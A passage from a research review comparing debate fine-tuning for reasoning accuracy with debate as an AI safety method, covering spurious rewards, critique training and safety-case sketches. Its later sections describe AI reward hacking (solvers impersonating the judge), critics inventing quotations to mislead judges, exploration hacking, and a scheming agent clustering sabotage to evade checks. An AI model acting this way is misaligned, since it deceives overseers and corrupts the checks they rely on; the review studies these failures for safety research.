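Other model families responded very differently. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers and essentially nothing from the other rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only from informative rewards, by at most 7.4 points, and lost up to 11.5 points with others. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points with the weaker rewards on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

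Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it has no means of running. On MATH-500, its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to about 90% or more. The model may have improved by writing code more often, without learning any new mathematics.

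In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain why random rewards favour one habit over another. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can push a token's probability. If the limit is 20% above the old value, a token with a probability of 0.05 stops gaining at 0.06, while a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so behaviour that was already common can become more common.

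*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the clipping effect is too small and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. According to the paper, stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong responses that can be rewarded by chance.

Another possible explanation is that the test questions were in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards shifts the model from reasoning towards recalling memorized answers.

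But leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards could raise scores on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used OLMo-2 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in its original training. One checkpoint started at 13.5%. In 16 runs with random rewards on responses from an earlier checkpoint, its best final score was 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points.

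Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, a checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no score rose above 23%. The instruction alone seems to have been enough to bring out behaviour that training could then reinforce.

The cause is still disputed, but the results matter for the debate studies because SDRL and the study by Xue and colleagues used only Qwen models. Since SDRL's baseline used the same models and correct labels, a peculiarity of Qwen should raise both scores. But if updates alone strengthen a useful habit, SDRL could still gain more, because it performs more updates than the baseline's 3,200.

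The Qwen quirk does not explain the gains that Srivastava and colleagues report very well, because their two Llama models gained an average of 9.3 points on GSM-Plus, slightly more than the four Qwen models' average of 8.7. But the reported gains may be inflated, since most of the published scores are the best of six training runs, and experiments by Mao and colleagues show how far a best run can be from the average.

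The quirk also affects the choice of control. Shao and colleagues found that TTRL worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Samanta and colleagues likewise found that TTRL helped Qwen-2B on GSM8K but harmed both Llama models. Beating TTRL on a Llama model is therefore weak evidence for debate, and ScPO is the better control.

Starting scores also require caution. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat what the original model achieves with a better prompt. Some debate studies report starting scores low enough that their gains might not pass this test. Samanta and colleagues give two starting scores for Llama-3B on GSM8K that are about 15 points apart.

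### Learning to criticise without debating

A model that trains on debates gets practice in finding mistakes, and it could get the same practice without a debate. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests this. Each training example contains a question, a response that may be wrong, and a critique of that response written by GPT-4o. The model learns to write the critique. At test time, it solves problems itself.

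Models trained on critiques beat models trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning by 4% to 10% on six maths benchmarks. The result held for Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, so it isn't limited to one model family. A critique-trained model also matched SimpleRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning with 140 times as much compute.

This is good evidence that learning to criticise can improve standalone answers, but the critiques came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Its explanations of the errors may have conveyed mathematical knowledge, and a model that debates copies of itself has no stronger model to learn from. SFT is also an easy baseline to beat. In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, it didn't improve standalone accuracy on average.

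*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) compares training a model to judge responses with training it on the tasks themselves. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, on 40,000 examples of judging responses. It matched or surpassed four models that other teams had built from the same base and trained directly on visual reasoning. The researchers also gave the same judgment training to one of those four, ThinkLite-VL-7B, and its performance on reasoning tasks improved further.

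The four models differed in their data and training methods, so this isn't a matched comparison. They also all started from a Qwen model. Still, the result makes it plausible that judging answers improves a model's ability to produce them. If so, showing the model two of its own solutions and rewarding it for saying which one is right might be enough to produce SDRL's standalone gain, without any debate.

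The null result of Park and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because their agents could see a verifier's scores and so may not have needed to find errors themselves.

### Larger models and other kinds of task

The largest model in the table whose size is public is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that Srivastava and colleagues trained. When answering alone, it gained an average of 3.4 points over five benchmarks. The 3B and 7B versions gained 3.7 and 2.8 points, and the 1.5B version gained 6.2. The benefit was largest for the smallest model and roughly level from 3B to 14B. There was no control at any of these sizes, so it's unclear whether ordinary training would have produced the same pattern. SDRL's standalone lead over DAPO was largest for its 8B model, but the baseline in that comparison may have been unusually weak.

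Most of the evidence on other kinds of task also comes from *Learning from Self-Debate*, which took models trained only on maths and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. It reports first-round votes, not single answers.

| First-round vote accuracy (%) | DAPO | SDRL, frequency pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 82.2 | 82.9 | +0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 79.8 | 80.6 | +0.8 |
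| Professional medicine | 81.9 | 81.4 | −0.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 43.7 | 49.5 | +5.8 |
| Average | 71.9 | 73.6 | +1.7 |

Almost all of the average improvement comes from HH-RLHF, where the model chooses the better of two responses. Random guessing would score 50%, so SDRL only raises the score from below chance to about chance. On the other three sets, the average difference is 0.3 points. The results therefore give little evidence that debate training on maths improves a model's first answers in other subjects.

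The researchers also tested news summarization, a task without a single correct answer. They scored each summary with ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases it shares with a human-written one. Before any debate, the ROUGE-1 score was 35.8 with DAPO, 36.0 with SDRL's frequency pairs and 35.6 with random pairs. The differences from DAPO are tiny, and only one of them is a gain.

Debate itself lowered the summaries' ROUGE-1 scores, which fell after two rounds to 32.8 with DAPO and 32.9 with frequency pairs. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap, a crude guide to quality because a good summary may use different words from the reference. But these results give no evidence that the gains on maths carry over to open-ended writing, which Srivastava and colleagues also list as untested with their method.

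### A fair experiment

A fair test would start every training run from the same base model weights, because models with equal starting scores can gain very different amounts from the same training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. The same training with correct rewards raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55% in each one's best run.

Every copy would train on the same questions, with the same number of generated tokens and the same number of updates. The table shows how four kinds of training could divide a budget equal to 16 full solutions per question.

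| Training | What the model writes | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 fresh solutions | The correct answer |
| Majority vote | 16 fresh solutions | The majority answer |
| Critique | 8 fresh solutions, then verdicts on pairs of them | The correct answer or the correct verdict |
| Debate | 8 fresh solutions, then 8 revised ones after reading rival solutions | The correct answer |

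Verdicts are shorter than solutions, so the critique model would write more than eight of them to use the same number of tokens. Debate training would also need a second version, with the debate's consensus as the label, to compare with majority-vote training. Comparing majority-vote training with debate training that uses correct labels would mix the effect of debate with the effect of better labels.

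The researchers would test each model alone, by a vote over independent answers, and after debate. The vote and the debate should use the same number of tokens. *MADA-RL* names this comparison as its most important missing test. The test questions should be newer than the base model, and the length limit should be high enough for responses to finish. The scoring program should accept answers in any reasonable format, and the untrained model should also get a good prompt.

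If ordinary reinforcement learning raised standalone scores as much as debate training did, extra practice at solving problems could account for gains like SDRL's. If critique training did as well, learning to judge solutions would be enough. A clear lead for debate over both would be evidence that revising an answer after reading rival solutions teaches a model something it can use alone. Repeating the experiment with a Llama or OLMo model would help show whether the results depend on something peculiar to Qwen, and an extra group trained with random rewards would show how much accuracy rises without useful feedback.

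Researchers would need to run each kind of training several times with different random seeds and report the average score, not the best. Suppose the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.95 points. A true lead of two points, roughly SDRL's average lead over DAPO, would be just over two standard errors. To measure a lead of 0.7 points, like the one Xue and colleagues found over TTRL, as confidently, researchers would need nearly 40 runs of each kind.

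## Debate training for safety and what accuracy gains say about it

Debate fine-tuning is easiest to test on maths problems, because researchers already know the answers. An older form of debate training, from AI safety, is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. For example, a capable model might recommend a research plan or vouch for complicated code, and its trainers would have to decide whether to reward it without being able to tell whether it was right.

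### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second copy of the model to help the judge. Training consists of many rounds of this game:

1. Both copies see a question, and each states an answer. They are free to choose the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true and useful information.
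4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and reinforcement learning makes the winner's behaviour more likely.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every argument about both places. If the debaters choose their strongest points, the single line of argument they follow is evidence of how a full debate would have ended.

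The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy win, so both do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues show how this could work with a debate about how many primes there are below 1,000. The correct answer is 168, but suppose Alice claims 170. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. If she says 97 below 500 and 73 above, Bob challenges the first figure, because the true number is 95. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about ten steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

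Irving and colleagues generalise the example with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who only checks proposed answers can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But trained models won't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes, so the theorem doesn't show that debate would work in practice.

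The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The debaters found their moves by searching through the possibilities, so the experiment tested the debate game without testing debate training.

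Irving and colleagues also say that after training, the model can simply state its answer without a debate, although it could still simulate one to strengthen the answer. The user therefore gets a standalone answer, so standalone accuracy matters as much here as in debate fine-tuning, but the 2018 paper did not measure it.

### Objections and replies

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They reply that the opponent earns a reward for exposing deception, and that the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters for being honest together, would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a program could check, so the debaters could settle on the same consistent lie. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool its reward function.

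Another worry is that human judges may decide badly, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and a debate may depend on concepts they don't understand. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and testing which kinds of question they judge well, but they leave it to experiments to show whether this is enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast in its title. If this holds generally, experiments that use a weak model in place of a human judge may underestimate how well debate works with human judges.

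Experiments with human debaters, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, revealed a more technical problem, the obfuscated argument. This is a chain of reasoning with a flaw that neither debater can find using the computation available. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say why, in which case lying is no longer harder than refuting a lie.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, are optimistic about a variant called prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks the answer into smaller claims, and the other assigns each claim a probability, so it can express doubt without locating the flaw. The variant gives useful answers only when small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. Otherwise it gives no answer, which is safe but unhelpful.

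The honest debater may also need too much computation. If the range of numbers in the prime example were enormous, Bob couldn't count the primes in each half to find out which of Alice's figures was false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many. These protocols remove a theoretical obstacle, but they don't show that training would find the honest strategy.

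### From winning debates to honest answers in use

Even if honesty is the winning strategy in debate, a developer still has to show that a trained model will be safe in use. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI research agent that works inside a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger they examine is sabotage, such as faking results.

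The argument has four steps:

1. Debate training has taught the model to play close to the best possible strategy.
2. When both debaters play that well, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use, because debates continue to check the agent's actions and the developers keep retraining it on the results.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

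The first step fails if the model deliberately avoids strategies that would win, so training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and they don't yet know how to rule it out. For the second step, they compare debate with an imaginary process that examines every argument and counterargument. Debate must reach nearly the same answers with a fraction of the work, and the human judgments both rely on must be mostly right.

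The fourth step requires a limit on how errors cluster as well as a low average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions in the same run. The agent takes two bad actions per run on average. If they occur independently, fewer than one run in 10,000 will contain ten or more. But a scheming agent could take ten bad actions in one run and none in the next four, and its error rate would still be 1%. It wouldn't need to remember earlier runs, because it could sabotage each run with a probability of one in five.

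Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper. A version of the model debates whether the paper is accurate, and the developers use the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row about three times in 10,000. But if the same misleading argument fooled the judge every time, five debates would offer no more protection than one.

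The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. This definition makes honesty measurable but doesn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, including its development.

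### Training debaters to win over a judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to find that training debaters to win could make a judge more accurate. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on short stories. The debaters, two copies of Llama-3-8B, could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. This simulated a judge who knows less than the debaters. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so one always argued for a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues had wanted debaters to choose their own answers, partly to avoid training them to deceive.

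The model first learned from transcripts of debates between humans and between GPT-4 debaters. In the next stage, it debated itself:

1. At each of its turns, the debater being trained wrote two alternative speeches for the same side.
2. The program continued the debate from each speech, and the judge stated how confident it was in that side at the end.
3. A variant of DPO made the speech that led to higher confidence more likely. Unlike ordinary DPO, it also used the size of the difference.

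Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge. On 433 test questions, its accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved. The trained debater beat its earlier, transcript-trained version 82.5% of the time. It also quoted almost twice as much of the story, which gave the judge more evidence.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training consultants to be more persuasive didn't improve the judge's accuracy. Averaged over training stages, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with a debate. But it was right 75% of the time when it saw speeches from two consultants side by side, one for each answer, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides.

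Rebuttals seem to have added little, since the judge was just as accurate after one round of speeches, when the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as after two. This is a weakness in the evidence for debate, because Irving and colleagues expected debate to work by having each debater expose the other's false claims.

Arnesen and colleagues did not test whether debate training improved the model's own answers. Before self-play, they asked the model to choose which of two answers to defend, and it chose the right one 66% of the time. They used these choices to sort the questions by difficulty and didn't repeat the test on the trained model. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because training rewarded persuasive speeches for wrong answers as well as right ones. The judge was right 77% of the time, compared with the model's 66%, even though the judge couldn't read the story.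 The debates seem to have brought out evidence that the model didn't use well when choosing for itself, although it had never been trained to choose.

### A test of the model's own answers

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured standalone accuracy. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the reward comes from another model acting as a judge. It is prone to reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

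Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems similar to those of AIME. The model wrote a solution as the solver, then a short critique of that solution as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The researchers based the rewards on these votes and did not use the correct answers. For example, if six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

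For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with a judge that saw only the solution, and separately with the correct answers as the reward.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak standalone accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6 |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7 |
| Known correct answer | 77.3 |

The model started slightly below 66.7%, the judge model's own score on the problems. Debate training raised its standalone accuracy by just over eight points, about two points more than training with the judge alone. This closed 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on correct answers.

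The difference after the peak may matter more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through, about 90% of its responses contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer.

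Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent. They don't address the possibility that slower training alone delayed reward hacking. They cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so a judge-only run at the lower learning rate would help measure the effect of slower training.

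Irving and colleagues had worried that training might cycle. Both debaters might become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then lying would work again. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching solvers and critics from different stages of training. They saw no clear cycles, and both solvers and critics seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through.

The critic's behaviour is less reassuring. It pointed out real gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing step-by-step reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge, but the solver then used capital letters and accusations too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues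 consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless researchers restrict the players.

In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate some of this. At deployment, they would keep only the solver's first answer. The critic can even lie, as long as its attacks push the solver towards correct answers. But they concede that a word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

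Other recent results suggest that debate works only under certain conditions. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a Qwen model in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates without training the debaters and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

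### How the two programmes differ

The table compares studies from the two programmes. The first four aim at accuracy and the last two at safety.

| Study | Source of the reward | Agents' interests | Who judges | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues | Majority answer after debate | Shared | Nobody | Accuracy alone and in groups |
| Park and colleagues | Verifier trained on correct answers | Largely shared | The verifier | Accuracy alone and in groups |
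| *Learning from Self-Debate* | Correct answers | Separate | An answer checker | Accuracy alone and in groups |
| *MADA-RL* | Correct answers | Separate | An answer checker | Accuracy alone and after debate |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Judge's confidence | Opposed | A model that can't read the story | Judge's accuracy and debaters' win rates |
| Kenton and colleagues | Judge's votes | Opposed | A weaker model | Accuracy alone and judge's reliability |

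The critics in *MADA-RL* seem closest to the opponents in a safety debate, because their reward was meant to favour correct answers when the generators are wrong. But a program checks each critic's answer, so a critic loses reward if a false objection leads it to a wrong answer. In the game Kenton and colleagues used, a critic earns a reward for a false objection if the judge believes it. Training for accuracy can therefore make critics better at finding errors without showing whether they would stay truthful when rewarded for persuading a judge.

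Like debate training for safety, consensus training needs no answer key. But it rewards agreement, so a copy that is alone in giving the right answer counts as wrong. In a safety debate, that copy could win by exposing the others' mistake, if the judge could follow the explanation. Replacing the judge with a majority vote would remove the incentive to expose a shared error.

### What accuracy gains can support

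A debate can expose lies only if models can find errors, so results from accuracy research are relevant to safety. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained agents corrected far more errors than they introduced, and the gap was wider than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it did so reasonably well, even on new problems. Both results suggest that models can learn to recognise errors.

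Accuracy gains also help to answer the objection that debate training may weaken models by taking up capacity they could have used for solving problems. Developers would be reluctant to use weaker models. In 2018, Irving and colleagues replied that training a model to answer directly may be harder than it looks, that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that an answer no one can explain may be too dangerous to use anyway.

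Some evidence now supports the second reply. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, training on rival solutions didn't make the models worse at answering alone. Most of their standalone scores were higher than the baseline's, although these models also had more training than the baseline.

Kenton and colleagues' results are more relevant because their reward came from a fallible judge. Debate fell short of training on correct answers but beat training with the judge alone, which is the comparison that matters when correct answers are unavailable. Debate was also more complex, and it required more computation because it needed more training steps to reach its peak.

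Buhl and colleagues call a model honest if it gives correct answers. By this standard, higher standalone accuracy brings a model closer to honesty, at least on the questions tested. The case for safety depends on whether the improvement extends to questions nobody can check.

### Where accuracy and honesty come apart

A critic that can identify a wrong answer may still fail to convince a judge that it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues trained another critic with correct answers, but rewarded this one for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge tended not to change its verdict. Learning to classify solutions correctly would count as a success in a study of accuracy, but a safety debate also requires the judge to accept the critic's point.

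Standalone accuracy can also rise when the debate is dishonest. In one experiment with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. Later in training, the critic often invented errors, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable than in ordinary debates. The solver still reached about the same peak accuracy, so its score alone would not have revealed the critic's deception.

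The same experiment gives some hope that training can correct models that know the answer and misreport it. The solver at first followed the instruction to answer wrongly, then learned to ignore it because correct answers won more often. But this also happened in training without debate, so it isn't evidence for debate itself. The researchers call prompted misalignment a mild test. A model with a hidden aim might lie only when no one could check its answers, and it would then score the same as an honest model on a maths benchmark, where answers can be checked.

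Honesty sometimes requires a model to admit that it doesn't know. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Most accuracy training gives no reward for this. With four possible answers, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being rewarded, while "I don't know" has none. Kenton and colleagues even penalized the solver in their experiment for giving no final answer. A model could therefore become more accurate while learning to hide its uncertainty.

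The most serious gap in the evidence concerns judges that a model can mislead. Confident language has no effect on an answer checker that compares one number with another, so gains under such a checker don't show how a model would treat a persuadable judge. Park and colleagues' verifier is a partial exception, because agents could learn to write solutions that it scores too highly. Accuracy gains can also be misleading. In the judge-only run in Kenton and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by about six points before it fell, so researchers who stopped at the peak would have reported a success.

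Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on tasks without clear right answers, with the results graded by a stronger model that takes no part in training. This would show whether the weaker judge's approval still tracks quality outside maths. However, the stronger model might share some of the judge's blind spots, and both would then give high marks to answers that exploited them. Tasks whose answers become known later, such as forecasts or experiments still in progress, would provide a more independent check.
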